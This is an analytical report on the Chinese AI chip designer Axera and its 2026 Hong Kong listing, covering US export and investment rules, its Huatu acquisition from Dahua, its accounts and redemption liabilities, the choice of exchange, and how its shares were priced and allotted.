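Suppliers need a licence to provide American goods, software or technology to organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For some companies on the list, the restrictions also cover chips made abroad with American tools.

Axera doesn't appear to be on the US Entity List, but the two companies ahead of it in Chinese edge inference are. The United States added Huawei and its chip unit HiSilicon in 2019, and in 2020 it barred foreign foundries that use American technology from making their chips without a licence. HiSilicon had been the leading supplier of chips for security cameras, but it lost much of that business to other designers once its stock ran down. The Commerce Department added Sophgo in January 2025, after reports that a chip the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

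So far, the list has probably helped Axera by weakening its competitors. But a chip designer can quickly lose a market when foundries stop working for it, as HiSilicon did, and Axera is much smaller than HiSilicon and has no profits to fall back on.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to businesses at least half owned by companies on the list, but that November it suspended the extension for a year. Based on Axera's known large shareholders, the extension probably would not have covered it.

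### US limits on investors

The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips and AI. It issued the rules on 28 October 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. American investors must report investments in Chinese companies that design ordinary chips, and they are banned from investing in those whose chips reach the performance limits for advanced AI chips in US export rules.

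Axera designs chips in China, so an American fund that invested in it privately would at least have had to report the deal. US rules might have banned the deal if the M97 chip's 700 TOPS are for 8-bit numbers.

The rules largely exempt shares that already trade on a stock exchange, so Americans could buy Axera's shares in the market after 10 February 2026. It was less clear whether they could buy in the offering itself, before trading began. The fact that Axera sold only in offshore transactions doesn't settle this, because the exemption it used for those sales comes from a different law.

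The documents on display with Axera's prospectus include an opinion from the US law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, but the list doesn't give its subject. The opinion probably dealt with one or both of the subjects covered in similar documents from other Hong Kong listings. King & Wood's *Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the activities of Lingyi iTech, another listing applicant, come under US export rules or could lead to sanctions. Hogan Lovells' *Memorandum of Advice* (2025) analyses what the US Treasury's investment rules meant for the Hong Kong listing of Pony AI, a self-driving car company.

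### Where Huatu came from

Axera's closest known link to a company on the Entity List is to Dahua, one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. In October 2023, Axera bought control of a business called Zhejiang Huatu. This is almost certainly Zhejiang Huatu Weixin, a chip company that Dahua founded in Hangzhou in October 2014, because the name, founding year and type of business all match.

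The Commerce Department added Dahua to the Entity List in October 2019, along with several other Chinese technology companies, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Nine months later, Dahua agreed to sell all of Huatu for RMB1.2 billion, according to Dahua's (大华股份) *关于签订全资子公司股权转让协议暨关联交易的公告* (2020). It had first moved its chip business, including staff, patents, chip layouts and inventory, into a new Huatu subsidiary. Audited figures that treat this business as if it had always belonged to Huatu show revenue of RMB304 million and a net profit of RMB52 million for 2019.

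Dahua said it was selling so it could focus on its main business. The sale may also have made it easier for Huatu to deal with foreign suppliers, though Dahua didn't give that as a reason.

Huatu kept some ties to Dahua after the sale. Three partnerships connected to Dahua insiders bought 40% of the company. Chen Ailing, one of Dahua's controlling shareholders, ran the largest and invested in the other two. Two funds managed by Xianyun (Shanghai) Investment Management bought another 44.6%, and four smaller investors took the rest.

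Axera probably bought its stake from some of these nine investors or their successors, since Dahua had agreed to sell its entire holding. Zhou Siyuan, an Axera director, previously worked for Xianyun, which was on the buyers' side of the Dahua sale. He left in July 2020, the month Dahua agreed to the sale, and then joined the manager of the Weihao funds, now Axera's largest outside shareholder group. He joined Axera's board in March 2024, five months after the Huatu purchase.

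Dahua may also be one of Axera's large customers. Dahua said in a 2020 notice that it would treat future business with Huatu as transactions with a related company, so it clearly thought that trade might continue. Axera does not name its five largest customers in its annual report, so there is no confirmation that Dahua, or any other company on a US list, is among them.

Selling chips to Dahua wouldn't automatically break US law. Dahua is on the Entity List, which restricts its access to products that fall under US export rules. A chip designed in China and made elsewhere in Asia often doesn't fall under those rules, unless American parts and technology make up more than a quarter of its value or a special rule applies. The larger risk for Axera would be commercial. Further US measures against Dahua could reduce its camera sales and therefore its chip orders, and supplying Dahua could make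 Axera a more likely target.

### Use in surveillance

Axera's chips are used in surveillance cameras. Its main products go into internet-connected cameras and coaxial cameras, which send video over the cables of older closed-circuit systems. Wang lists "smart security" first among the chips' uses, ahead of smart homes and cars, and Finet mentions detection and traffic management. The AX8850 can also add AI to an existing surveillance network.

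"Security camera" can mean anything from a household doorbell to a city-wide police system, and these descriptions don't distinguish between them. Axera says its "Night Vision" chips sell in both commercial and consumer markets and that Chinese brands use them in products for export. Traffic management is the only listed use whose end users are clearly public authorities. Huatu's history connects part of Axera's business to a company that the United States has penalised over Xinjiang, but it isn't evidence that Axera's own chips are used there.

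## What did the accounts show before the listing, and what did the listing change?

Axera's revenue grew elevenfold between 2022 and 2025, but its loss also grew every year. The figures below come from Axera's annual report, except those for research spending in 2022 and 2023, which come from LiveReport (2026), a data service that covers Hong Kong listings.

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
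|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50.2 | 230.1 | 472.9 | 561.7 |
| Gross profit | 13.0 | 59.2 | 99.4 | 121.3 |
| Gross margin | 25.9% | 25.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Research and development | 446 | 515 | 589 | 596 |
| Loss | 611.6 | 743.1 | 904.2 | 1,184.2 |
| Adjusted loss | 444.1 | 542.5 | 627.7 | 634.5 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of the chips, and gross margin is that profit as a share of revenue. Over the four years, Axera had revenue of about RMB1.3 billion and spent RMB2.1 billion on research and development alone.

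### Huatu and the doubling of revenue

Axera's revenue rose 105% in 2024, which Wang attributes to the company shipping more chips and having bought Huatu. Shipments of on-device chips rose 69%, from 46.4 million to 78.4 million, and average revenue per chip rose from about RMB4.5 to RMB5.7.

Huatu probably accounts for much of this growth. Axera took control on 31 October 2023, so its accounts include two months of Huatu's sales in 2023 and twelve in 2024. Huatu's revenue in 2024 was RMB339.4 million. If it sold at a steady pace and only to outside customers, the ten extra months added about RMB283 million, more than the group's increase of RMB243 million. Huatu added less if it also sold to other Axera companies, because group revenue excludes those sales. Axera doesn't say how large they were.

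Buying Huatu added revenue but no profit. Huatu lost RMB75.8 million in 2024, although its chip business had been profitable under Dahua. More than half of the loss probably came from amortisation, the yearly write-down of the technology and trademarks that Axera recorded when it bought the company.

Axera's gross margin fell by almost five percentage points in 2024. Just over half of that drop came from the loss of nearly all income from a small "other" category that had little to do with chips. In 2023 this category earned about RMB8 million of gross profit at a 95% margin. Without it, Axera's overall gross margin that year would have been about 23%.

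### A slow nine months and a fast last quarter

In the first nine months of 2025, revenue grew only 5.8%, to RMB269.0 million. On-device revenue fell from RMB244 million to RMB235 million as Axera dropped some low-margin products. All the growth came from edge AI and car chips, whose combined revenue rose from RMB10 million to about RMB33 million.

Investors who read the prospectus in January 2026 saw only those nine months of 2025. Axera Semiconductor's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reported better full-year figures, with growth of 18.8%. Subtracting the first nine months leaves RMB292.7 million for the last quarter, 34% more than a year earlier and more than in the previous three quarters combined.

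Customers owed Axera RMB166.9 million at the end of 2025, down from RMB222.0 million a year earlier, despite the much stronger last quarter. A rush of sales just before the end of the year can be a warning sign, because a company can ship more chips than its customers need and record the revenue before anyone pays, but the fall in the amount owed doesn't fit that pattern.

### What one chip earns

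Dividing Wang's 2024 revenue figures by the number of chips shipped gives each product's average selling price. Multiplying that price by the gross margin gives a rough gross profit per chip. Wang gives one margin for all on-device products, so the split between the two kinds of camera chip is approximate.

| Product, 2024 | Revenue | Chips shipped | Average price | Gross profit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
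| Main camera chips | RMB360 million | 49.9 million | RMB7.2 | RMB1.4 |
| Supporting camera chips | RMB85 million | 28.5 million | RMB3.0 | RMB0.6 |
| Edge AI chips | RMB18.6 million | about 100,000 | about RMB185 | about RMB78 |
| Car chips | RMB6.7 million | 85,000 | about RMB79 | about RMB42 |

Axera sold a more expensive product in 2022, when it shipped fewer than a million camera chips at an average of RMB48 each. In 2023 it shipped 28.8 million main camera chips at about RMB6 each.

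At RMB1.4 per chip, Axera would have had to sell about 410 million main camera chips to pay for its 2024 research, eight times as many as it sold. Based on Axera's 6.8% share of the world market, 410 million is between a third and a little over half of all such chips, depending on whether CIC counted the supporting ones. Axera would have had to outsell the market leader to cover its research alone, before paying for sales staff or administration.

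An edge AI chip earns as much gross profit as about 54 main camera chips, which helps explain why Axera is keen on that business. But Axera would have to sell 7.5 million edge chips to pay for a year's research, about nine times as many as CIC counted in the whole Chinese market. At these prices, none of the three businesses could support the company alone. Axera needs either much higher volumes in all three or much more expensive chips, such as the M97.

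### Shares that counted as debt

A large part of Axera's reported loss came from the terms on which early investors had bought their shares, and involved no cash payment.

These investors could require Axera to buy the shares back if it failed to complete a qualifying public offering by an agreed date. They could also do so if Axera, or the partnerships that hold shares for Qiu and the employees, seriously broke the investment agreements. The price was what the investor had paid, plus simple interest of 6% or 8% a year and any dividends declared but not yet paid.

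Money from selling shares normally counts as equity because the company never has to return it. But events outside Axera's control could have forced it to repay this money, so accounting rules required it to record a debt, called a redemption liability, and to add the growing interest to its losses.

Suppose an investor pays RMB100 for shares with 8% interest, and Axera spends all of it on research within a year:

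| | Cash | Redemption liability | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor pays | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One year later | 0 | 108 | −108 |
| The company lists and the right ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Axera reports a loss of RMB108 for the year, though it has spent only RMB100. When it lists, its equity rises by RMB108 without any money coming in.

The real liability grew from RMB2,852.4 million at the start of 2024 to RMB7,091.3 million at the end of 2025. New shares with these rights accounted for RMB3,603.6 million of the increase. The other RMB635.4 million came from growth in the amount owed on the shares, which added RMB225.0 million to Axera's losses in 2024 and RMB410.4 million in 2025.

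### Two figures for the same nine months

Reports put Axera's loss for the first nine months of 2025 at either about RMB830 million or about RMB856 million. eWeek's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Axera Semiconductor Targets $379M in Hong Kong IPO* gives RMB855.7 million, citing the company's filing, and LiveReport and Wang both give the rounded RMB856 million.

The lower number is almost certainly the part of the loss that belonged to Axera's own shareholders. Outside investors owned part of Huatu until 2025, and the accounts assign them a share of its losses. Their share was RMB25.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to Axera Semiconductor's interim results. For the full year, outside owners of all subsidiaries bore RMB34.9 million, of which RMB8.9 million came from a subsidiary founded in November. That leaves the same RMB25.9 million, so their share didn't change between June and September:

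855.7 − 25.9 = RMB829.8 million

RMB855.7 million is therefore the loss of the whole group, and the right figure to compare with its revenue.

The same distinction explains an apparent miss in Axera's forecast. Wang reports that the company expected a comprehensive loss of no more than RMB1,150 million for 2025. The group's total loss was RMB1,184.8 million, but the shareholders' part was RMB1,149.9 million, just within the forecast.

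According to eWeek, Axera blamed its losses mainly on research and the cost of expanding its sales channels. Those costs explain why it loses money, but not why the nine-month loss grew by RMB165 million from a year earlier. Research spending fell 8% over those months. The operating loss, which excludes financing costs, rose by only about RMB35 million, so most of the increase must have come from the redemption liabilities.

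### What the adjusted loss leaves out

Axera also publishes an adjusted loss, which excludes three costs:

| RMB million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the year | 904.2 | 1,184.2 |
| Less growth in redemption liabilities | 225.0 | 410.4 |
| Less share-based pay | 51.5 | 115.5 |
| Less listing costs | 0 | 23.8 |
| Adjusted loss | 627.7 | 634.5 |

Leaving out the charge on the redemption liabilities is reasonable, because Axera paid nothing for it and most of it ended with the listing. Axera did have to pay the listing costs, but it won't have to pay them every year.

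Leaving share-based pay out of the adjusted loss is harder to justify. Without it, Axera would probably have to offer higher salaries. The shares cost the company no cash, but they dilute the other owners. About two thirds of the 2025 amount, RMB78.7 million, went to directors, supervisors and some of the other highest-paid staff. If the adjusted loss had included share-based pay, it would have risen 10% in 2025, from RMB679 million to RMB750 million, instead of 1%.

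Even after adjustments, Axera's loss was 113% of its revenue in 2025, down from 133% in 2024 and 884% in 2022. The ratio fell because revenue grew much faster than research spending, though research alone still cost more than Axera's revenue in 2025.

That spending rose only 1.3% in 2025, but Axera also added RMB284.4 million of intellectual property licences, up from RMB30.0 million in 2024. For a chip designer, these are usually rights to use ready-made circuit designs. Axera records the licences as assets and spreads their cost over one to three years, so its 2025 loss excludes much of that cost, which will be recorded in 2026 and later.

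Axera's operations used RMB679.9 million of cash in 2025, and the company spent another RMB359.5 million on equipment and intangible assets. The total was about RMB1,039 million, up from RMB644 million in 2024.

### Why equity was minus RMB4.8 billion

At the end of 2025, Axera had RMB946 million in cash and financial investments, mostly products sold by banks. At that year's rate of spending, this would have lasted about eleven months. It also owed banks RMB981 million. The company needed new money, but its position wasn't nearly as bad as its reported equity suggests:

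| 31 December 2025 | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Everything Axera owned | 3,600.2 |
| Less bank loans, unpaid bills and other ordinary debts | −1,317.1 |
| Left over before redemption liabilities | 2,283.1 |
| Less redemption liabilities | −7,091.3 |
| Equity | −4,808.2 |

Without the redemption liabilities, Axera would have had positive equity of almost RMB2.3 billion. Axera couldn't have paid those liabilities, and its investors had little reason to demand payment while a listing was close. In June 2025 they agreed to give up their redemption rights just before Axera first applied to list, but the rights would return if Axera withdrew the application, if a regulator or exchange rejected it, or if Axera failed to list by the end of 2027. The liabilities therefore stayed in the accounts until trading began.

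Axera's purchase of another 41.95% of Huatu in 2025 made the deficit larger. Axera paid RMB1,343.0 million, mostly by issuing 52.7 million new shares at RMB22.02 each. Because it already controlled Huatu, accounting rules treated the purchase as a deal between owners, so Axera recorded no new asset and deducted the whole price from equity. The new shares also carried redemption rights, so the purchase added RMB1,161.2 million to the redemption liabilities.

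At that price, all of Huatu is worth about RMB3.2 billion. Dahua agreed to sell it for RMB1.2 billion in 2020. The annual report is inconsistent about how much of Huatu Axera owned before the deal. A note gives Axera's stake as 57.07%, but a table assigns that same percentage of Huatu's 2024 loss to the other owners.

Some of Axera's assets are also hard to value. Goodwill from the first Huatu purchase, in 2023, makes up RMB908.2 million, a quarter of its assets. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets acquired, such as patents and inventory. A company must write it down if the acquired business no longer justifies the price.

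Axera tested this goodwill and found no need for a write-down. It estimated that the business unit was worth RMB8.9 billion, about three times its value in the accounts. But the estimate relies on a ten-year forecast in which revenue grows by as much as 86% in a year and gross margin never falls below 30.65%. Axera's gross margin didn't exceed 26% in any year from 2022 to 2025. KPMG, the auditor, examined the test as a key audit matter, one of the most significant parts of its work, and gave the accounts a clean opinion. A future write-down would reduce equity but not cash.

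### From minus 4.8 to plus 3.8 billion

By 30 June 2026, equity had risen to RMB3,829.2 million. Axera's interim results contain every step between the two figures:

| | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Equity on 31 December 2025 | −4,808.2 |
| Redemption liability cancelled on listing | +6,687.7 |
| New shares sold, after costs | +2,566.3 |
| Total comprehensive loss for the half-year | −687.2 |
| Share-based pay | +70.6 |
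| Equity on 30 June 2026 | 3,829.2 |

Share-based pay appears as an addition because the loss already includes it as a cost, although Axera paid with shares instead of cash.

Axera's equity rose by RMB8,637 million in six months, but most of the increase brought in no cash. The cancelled liability, which Axera moved from debt to equity on 10 February, was equal to 77% of the increase. The only cash in the increase was the RMB2,566.3 million from new shares, and the half-year's loss offset about a quarter of that gain.

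The cancellation still mattered to buyers of shares in the offering, because it made every share rank equally. Until then, the early investors had a claim to be repaid with interest, which could have left little for ordinary shareholders if the company had failed.

The early investors were probably glad to exchange their redemption rights for ordinary listed shares. Axera's loss-per-share calculation suggests that about 324 million shares had these rights, so the cancelled claim averaged RMB20.6 per share. The offer price of HK$28.20 was worth roughly RMB25. Even investors who had paid RMB22.02 in the last private round were owed only about RMB23.8 after a year's interest at 8%, less than a share was worth at the offer price. But the investors now bore the risk that the price would fall.

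### The redemption rights that remain

Another RMB466.9 million of redemption liabilities remained on 30 June 2026. They belong to Chongqing Chuangyuan, a technology subsidiary that Axera set up in November 2025 with two outside investors, OmniVision and Anhui Shenji. Axera agreed to put in RMB455 million for 36.4% of the subsidiary. It controls a majority of the votes through an agreement with a partnership for employees.

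OmniVision paid RMB300 million in cash for 24%. Anhui Shenji received the same stake for technology valued at RMB300 million, but had delivered half of it by the end of 2025. The rest was due in September 2026, and its delivery would probably increase the liability by a similar amount.

Both investors can demand their investment back, with simple interest of 6% a year, if Chongqing Chuangyuan doesn't complete its own public offering by an agreed date or if control of it changes without everyone's consent. Axera hasn't published the date. If the investors use this right, Axera will have to pay them in cash, including the partner that contributed technology. The amount owed in June was about a fifth of the cash, deposits and financial investments the group then held.

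## Why did Axera and other Chinese chipmakers list in Hong Kong?

Axera needed to list soon because it was running low on cash and its early investors could demand repayment if it stayed private too long. It could apply to Shanghai's STAR Market, a New York exchange or Hong Kong, all of which accept unprofitable companies.

### Shanghai, New York or Hong Kong

The Shanghai Stock Exchange opened the STAR Market for technology companies in 2019. Only one of its five entry tests requires a profit. The table compares the three tests most relevant to a loss-making chip designer with their Hong Kong equivalents.

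| Test | Minimum market value | Minimum revenue in the latest year | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, second test | RMB1.5 billion | RMB200 million | Research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| STAR, fourth test | RMB3 billion | RMB300 million | None |
| STAR, fifth test | RMB4 billion | None | A large potential market and proven progress |
| Hong Kong, market value and revenue test | HK$4 billion | HK$500 million | Three-year trading record |
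| Hong Kong, Chapter 18C, commercial | HK$4 billion | HK$250 million | Heavy research spending and backing from experienced technology investors |
| Hong Kong, Chapter 18C, pre-commercial | HK$8 billion | None | As above, with stricter conditions |

In March 2023, Hong Kong introduced Chapter 18C, special rules for "specialist technology companies" such as makers of AI chips and robots. The market values shown for it are temporarily reduced until August 2027.

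With revenue of RMB473 million in 2024 and a valuation of RMB10.6 billion, Axera passed the second and fourth STAR tests on paper, but passing a test doesn't guarantee a listing. In August 2023 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the mainland regulator, slowed new listings to support falling share prices, and for nearly two years very few loss-making companies were able to list. It reversed course in June 2025, reviving the fifth test and creating a separate STAR tier for unprofitable companies, but by then Axera was already spending money on its Hong Kong listing.

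Shanghai then moved quickly for the companies Beijing most wanted listed. Moore Threads, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most large AI models, had its application accepted on 30 June 2025. Its shares began trading on 5 December and closed that day at more than five times their offer price. The listing process probably took about as long as Axera's in Hong Kong. A smaller company with many domestic rivals, like Axera, couldn't count on the same treatment.

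Regulation was a bigger obstacle to a New York listing than the exchanges' entry requirements. Nasdaq accepts companies with small revenues and no profit if their market value is high enough. But a Chinese company also needs the CSRC's clearance to list there, and US law can force its shares off the exchange if American inspectors can't check its auditor's work. US limits on investment in Chinese chips added another risk. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, left the New York Stock Exchange in 2019. Montage Technology, a Chinese designer of chips that connect servers' memory to their processors, raised $71 million on Nasdaq in 2013, went private a year later, and then listed in Shanghai before coming to Hong Kong, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese chipmakers Montage, Axera file for Hong Kong IPOs* (2026).

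A Hong Kong listing gives a company freely convertible currency and access to foreign investors. It also makes later fundraising easier, which matters to a company that spends cash as fast as Axera does. Shareholders can give the board a general mandate each year to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of existing shares, and the board can then sell them within days. A company listed on Shanghai's STAR Market normally needs a regulatory review for each new sale.

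### From the application to the prospectus

A company applying to list in Hong Kong normally publishes a draft prospectus when it applies. Lontium, a chip designer already listed in Shanghai, did so in June 2026, with a warning that the offering might never happen. In May 2025 the exchange began to let specialist technology and biotechnology companies apply confidentially. Axera did so, which kept its accounts and customer figures from rivals for several more months and meant that few people would have known if the exchange had turned it down.

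Axera also had to file with the CSRC, which has required such filings from mainland companies listing abroad since March 2023. Companies must file within three working days of applying overseas. The CSRC then checks whether the listing complies with Chinese rules, including those on national security, foreign ownership and data, and its questions can take months to answer. Although this is formally a filing, not an approval, the Hong Kong exchange won't hold its hearing until the CSRC has finished. Axera needed the same clearance to convert its existing shares into H shares.

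The exchange and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) send the company written questions. Since October 2024 they have aimed to finish their review within 40 business days if two rounds of questions are enough. For large companies already listed on the mainland, the target is 30. Neither target includes the time the company takes to reply.

*爱芯元智半导体股份有限公司(H0346)*, Reportify's collection of Axera's filings, includes the post-hearing document that the company published on 25 January. It carried a warning that it was incomplete and could still change materially. Axera could not offer shares to the public until it had registered the final prospectus. Because Axera had applied confidentially, investors had only five days with its accounts before they could apply for shares, whereas Lontium's investors will have had months.

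### Which test did Axera meet?

Axera almost certainly listed under the ordinary market value and revenue test, not Chapter 18C. Its 2024 revenue was about HK$515 million at that year's average exchange rate, or roughly HK$530 million at the January 2026 rate, just above the HK$500 million minimum. The offer price valued the company at four times the required HK$4 billion.

The size of the Hong Kong public offer also suggests that Axera listed under the ordinary test rather than Chapter 18C. Qi reports in *Mainland AI chip supplier Axera trades flat in Hong Kong debut* that retail investors applied for HK$22.34 billion of shares, 74.4 times the amount on offer to them. That puts the retail portion at about HK$300 million, or a tenth of the offering. The retail portion of a Chapter 18C offering normally starts at 5%, as illustrated by the allotment results of Denglin, a GPU designer that listed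 in November 2026.

Two other clues are weaker. HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026) gives Axera's short name as "AXERA", without the "-P" that marks a pre-commercial company such as Denglin, but commercial companies under Chapter 18C don't have the "-P" either. Axera's confidential application might suggest Chapter 18C, since the exchange created confidential filing for specialist technology companies, but a company in a specialist industry can still have enough revenue for the ordinary test. 中金在线's *18C特专科技公司香港IPO总结* (2026) notes that some companies first apply under Chapter 18C and then reapply outside it.

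Axera passed the revenue test so narrowly that it would probably have failed without buying Huatu. It would have passed without Huatu only if Huatu sold nearly everything to other Axera companies. Had it failed, Axera could still have applied under Chapter 18C if its remaining sales were above HK$250 million. The GPU designer Biren used that route with 2024 revenue of about RMB337 million.

### First listings and second listings

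Axera's offering was the smallest of six large Chinese chip offerings in Hong Kong in the first six weeks of 2026. The table also includes three later offerings. The amounts for Nexchip and Ingenic are the maximum each sought, announced before trading began, so the table gives no first-day change for them.

| Company | Already traded on the mainland? | First day of trading, 2026 | Amount raised | First-day change |
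|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | No | 2 January | HK$5.58 billion | +76% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | No | 8 January | HK$3.68 billion | +8% |
| OmniVision | Shanghai | 12 January | HK$4.80 billion | about +15% |
| GigaDevice | Shanghai | 13 January | HK$4.68 billion | about +40% |
| Montage | Shanghai | 9 February | HK$7.04 billion | about +65% |
| Axera | No | 10 February | HK$2.96 billion | 0% |
| Nexchip | Shanghai | 10 July (planned) | up to HK$6.98 billion | – |
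| Ingenic | Shenzhen | Offer opened in August | up to HK$3.22 billion | – |
| Denglin | No | 10 November | HK$1.41 billion | −8% |

Davis Polk's *Montage Technology HK$7.04 billion Hong Kong IPO* calls Montage's offering the largest in Hong Kong by a Chinese chip company in 20 years. The terms of the later offerings come from Dina's *China’s Nexchip seeks up to $890m in Hong Kong share sale* (2026) and TechNode's *Ingenic launches HK$3.2 billion Hong Kong share offering* (2026).

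A first-day gain means something different for a company that already trades in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Such companies usually sell their Hong Kong shares for less than the mainland price. The gap can last because most investors can't buy a share in one city and sell it in the other, but it still gives buyers a reason to think the new shares are cheap. Part of Montage's gain probably came from this gap narrowing.

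Axera had no mainland share price, so Biren and Iluvatar CoreX are the better comparisons. Both design GPUs for data centres and both were losing money. Biren rose 76% on its first day, Iluvatar rose 8%, and Axera, which listed less than six weeks after Biren, was flat. Qi attributes Axera's flat debut to investors turning towards profitable industry leaders. Montage, which listed the day before Axera, fits this explanation, as it earned $190 million on sales of $512 million in 2024. But Axera sells cheap camera chips, while Biren offers a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's products, and this could explain much of the gap between them even without a change in investors' mood.

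Amicro, which makes chips and software for mobile robots, rose 38% on its first day of trading, 12 November, two days after Denglin's fall, according to 东方财富网's *一微科技登陆港交所，港股18C板块扩容至29家* (2026).

### Why so many came

New listings in Hong Kong raised US$22.45 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 57% more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Chinese tech manufacturers rush to list in Hong Kong* (2026). 中金在线 reports a higher total of HK$210.2 billion, or about US$27 billion, from 87 listings.

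Hong Kong's Chapter 18C listing rules helped some loss-making companies, but they can't explain most of the boom. In *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules*, Ng (2026) credits an AI-driven surge of Chapter 18C listings with pushing Hong Kong past New York. But by 中金在线's count, only 13 of the 87 companies used Chapter 18C, and they raised HK$29.8 billion, or 14% of the money. Second listings by mainland companies were a large part of the rest. At the end of June, five technology manufacturers were seeking up to HK$44.1 billion in total, and the largest was Luxshare, an Apple supplier already listed in Shenzhen.

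Chinese policy encouraged listings both in Hong Kong and on the mainland. In April 2024 the CSRC said it would support leading mainland companies seeking to list in Hong Kong. Beijing also wants chip and AI companies to raise money at home, as part of its effort to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reports that mainland technology listings were on course for their best year since 2023, but had raised only US$3.1 billion by late June. US export controls make chip designers' need for capital more urgent, because the controls create demand for Chinese chips and also make them harder to produce. eWeek likewise links the wave of listings to geopolitical limits and rising demand for AI.

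The companies themselves mostly cite growth abroad. MetaX, another GPU designer, announced plans for a Hong Kong listing less than six months after its debut on the STAR Market. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale* that the company told shareholders the sale would support its international expansion and improve its governance. It planned to sell no more than 5% of the enlarged company, so it was clearly not abandoning Shanghai. Nexchip, a state-backed foundry, needed money for a $5.1 billion factory in Hefei. Its offering would cover at most about 17% of the cost, but Dina argues that much of its purpose was to reach foreign investors who can't easily buy Nexchip's shares in Shanghai.

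Axera's case is simpler. It had no mainland listing, and when it started preparing to list, Shanghai was still nearly closed to companies with losses like its own. Hong Kong was the only one of the three markets where it could expect to be allowed to list and to find enough buyers.

### Too many applications, too little checking

The rush strained the banks that prepare applications, known as sponsors. In December 2025 the SFC and the exchange wrote to sponsors about poor drafts and slow or inadequate answers to their questions. At the end of January 2026, as Axera was launching its offering, the SFC sent all sponsors a circular about serious deficiencies in their work. The SFC criticised firms for taking on more listings than their experienced staff could supervise, and told them to review their resources. The regulators had also suspended their review of some applications, though there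 is no sign that Axera's was one of them.

Companies kept applying to list in Hong Kong, with 22 applications in the week to 4 July, according to 钛媒体's *一周22企递表港交所* (2026). Nearly half came from AI and chip companies, and five came from companies already listed on the mainland. One applicant, the AI computing company SiliconFlow, was 34 months old, and its valuation had risen more than 33-fold in three years. That week's total exaggerates the usual pace, because accounts for the previous year become too old to use after June. In one week of September, 钛媒体 found only two new applicants, including ASR Microelectronics, a Shanghai-listed designer of mobile chips.

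By mid-November, 347 companies were waiting for a hearing, and another 10 had passed theirs but not yet listed (Zhu 朱, 2026, *AI等硬科技企业密集赴港上市 商业化验证成为估值分水岭*). At the pace of the first half of the year, Hong Kong would need two years to list them all, although many will probably withdraw or fail.

Several specialists interviewed in that article doubt that investors will keep paying for technology alone. Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, says AI companies tend to list at high valuations that later fall. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, expects investors to favour companies with steady orders and standard products, and regulators to take longer over applicants with unclear business models or weak accounts. Axera only partly meets these criteria because it has standard products but heavy losses.

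## How were the shares priced and shared out?

Axera fixed its share price at HK$28.20 in the prospectus, before the public could order any shares. Many companies instead publish a price range or a maximum, and set the final price after investors have placed their orders.

### A price fixed in advance

When a company publishes a price range, its banks spend several days asking institutions how many shares they would buy at different prices, a process called bookbuilding. Suppose a company has 100 shares to sell at between HK$24 and HK$30. Institutions order 70 shares at any price up to HK$30, and another 80 at any price up to HK$27. At HK$30 the company would have 30 shares left over, so it sells at HK$27 and cannot fill every order. Members of the public usually pay the top price when they apply and get the difference back if the final price is lower.

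Montage, which launched its offering on the same day as Axera, left its price open in this way. SiliconANGLE reported that Montage's shares would cost "up to" HK$106.89. The company sold 65.9 million of them and raised HK$7.04 billion, so it must have charged the maximum.

With a fixed price, the banks have to sound out investors before the launch. By the time Axera published the prospectus, 16 investors had committed to buy almost half the offering, which was its best evidence that HK$28.20 would attract buyers. Other institutions placed orders during the following week, but they could choose only how many shares to ask for, not the price.

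Heavy demand from the public can push a price towards the top of a range, according to HKEX's *Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* (2025), but it couldn't do that in Axera's offering. The exchange had considered letting companies raise the price by up to 10% after publishing the prospectus, and dropped the idea in August 2025. If Axera had set its price too low, it would have raised less money than it could have.

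### Why the public got 10%

Since 4 August 2025, companies listing in Hong Kong have had two ways to divide shares between institutions and the public. Under Mechanism A, the public starts with 5% of the offering and gets more if enough people apply. Moving shares from institutions to the public in this way is called clawback. Under Mechanism B, the company chooses the public's portion at the start and nothing moves afterwards. HKEX (2025) sets out the percentages:

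| Public orders, as a multiple of the shares first set aside | Public's portion under Mechanism A | Public's portion under Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 times | 5% | Fixed at 10% to 60% |
| 15 to under 50 times | 15% | No change |
| 50 to under 100 times | 25% | No change |
| 100 times or more | 35% | No change |

Axera chose Mechanism B, as Finet (2026) reported at the launch, and set aside the minimum, a tenth of the offering, for the public. That came to 10,491,520 shares, which Axera rounded up to 10,491,600 to make whole lots of 100. The other 94,423,600 shares went to institutions.

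HKEX doesn't let companies listing under Chapter 18C use Mechanism B, which confirms that Axera listed under the ordinary rules.

Under Mechanism A, the public would have received 36.7 million shares, three and a half times as many as it got. Axera would have set aside 5% of the offering for the public at first, and the public's final orders, for about 1.1 billion shares, were some 210 times that amount, enough to trigger the highest clawback. The cornerstone investors had a guaranteed allotment, so the extra shares would have come from the other institutions, whose part of the offering would have fallen from 41% to 16%.

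HKEX wanted to spare institutions that uncertainty. It argues that fund managers will study a company more carefully if they can count on a worthwhile allotment, and that this makes the price more accurate. In HKEX's consultation, 61% of the organisations that answered the question supported limiting the public's portion, but only 8% of the individuals did. Some opponents said that institutions that received fewer shares than they wanted would buy more in the market afterwards and support the price, and that a few large holders might sell as soon as trading began.

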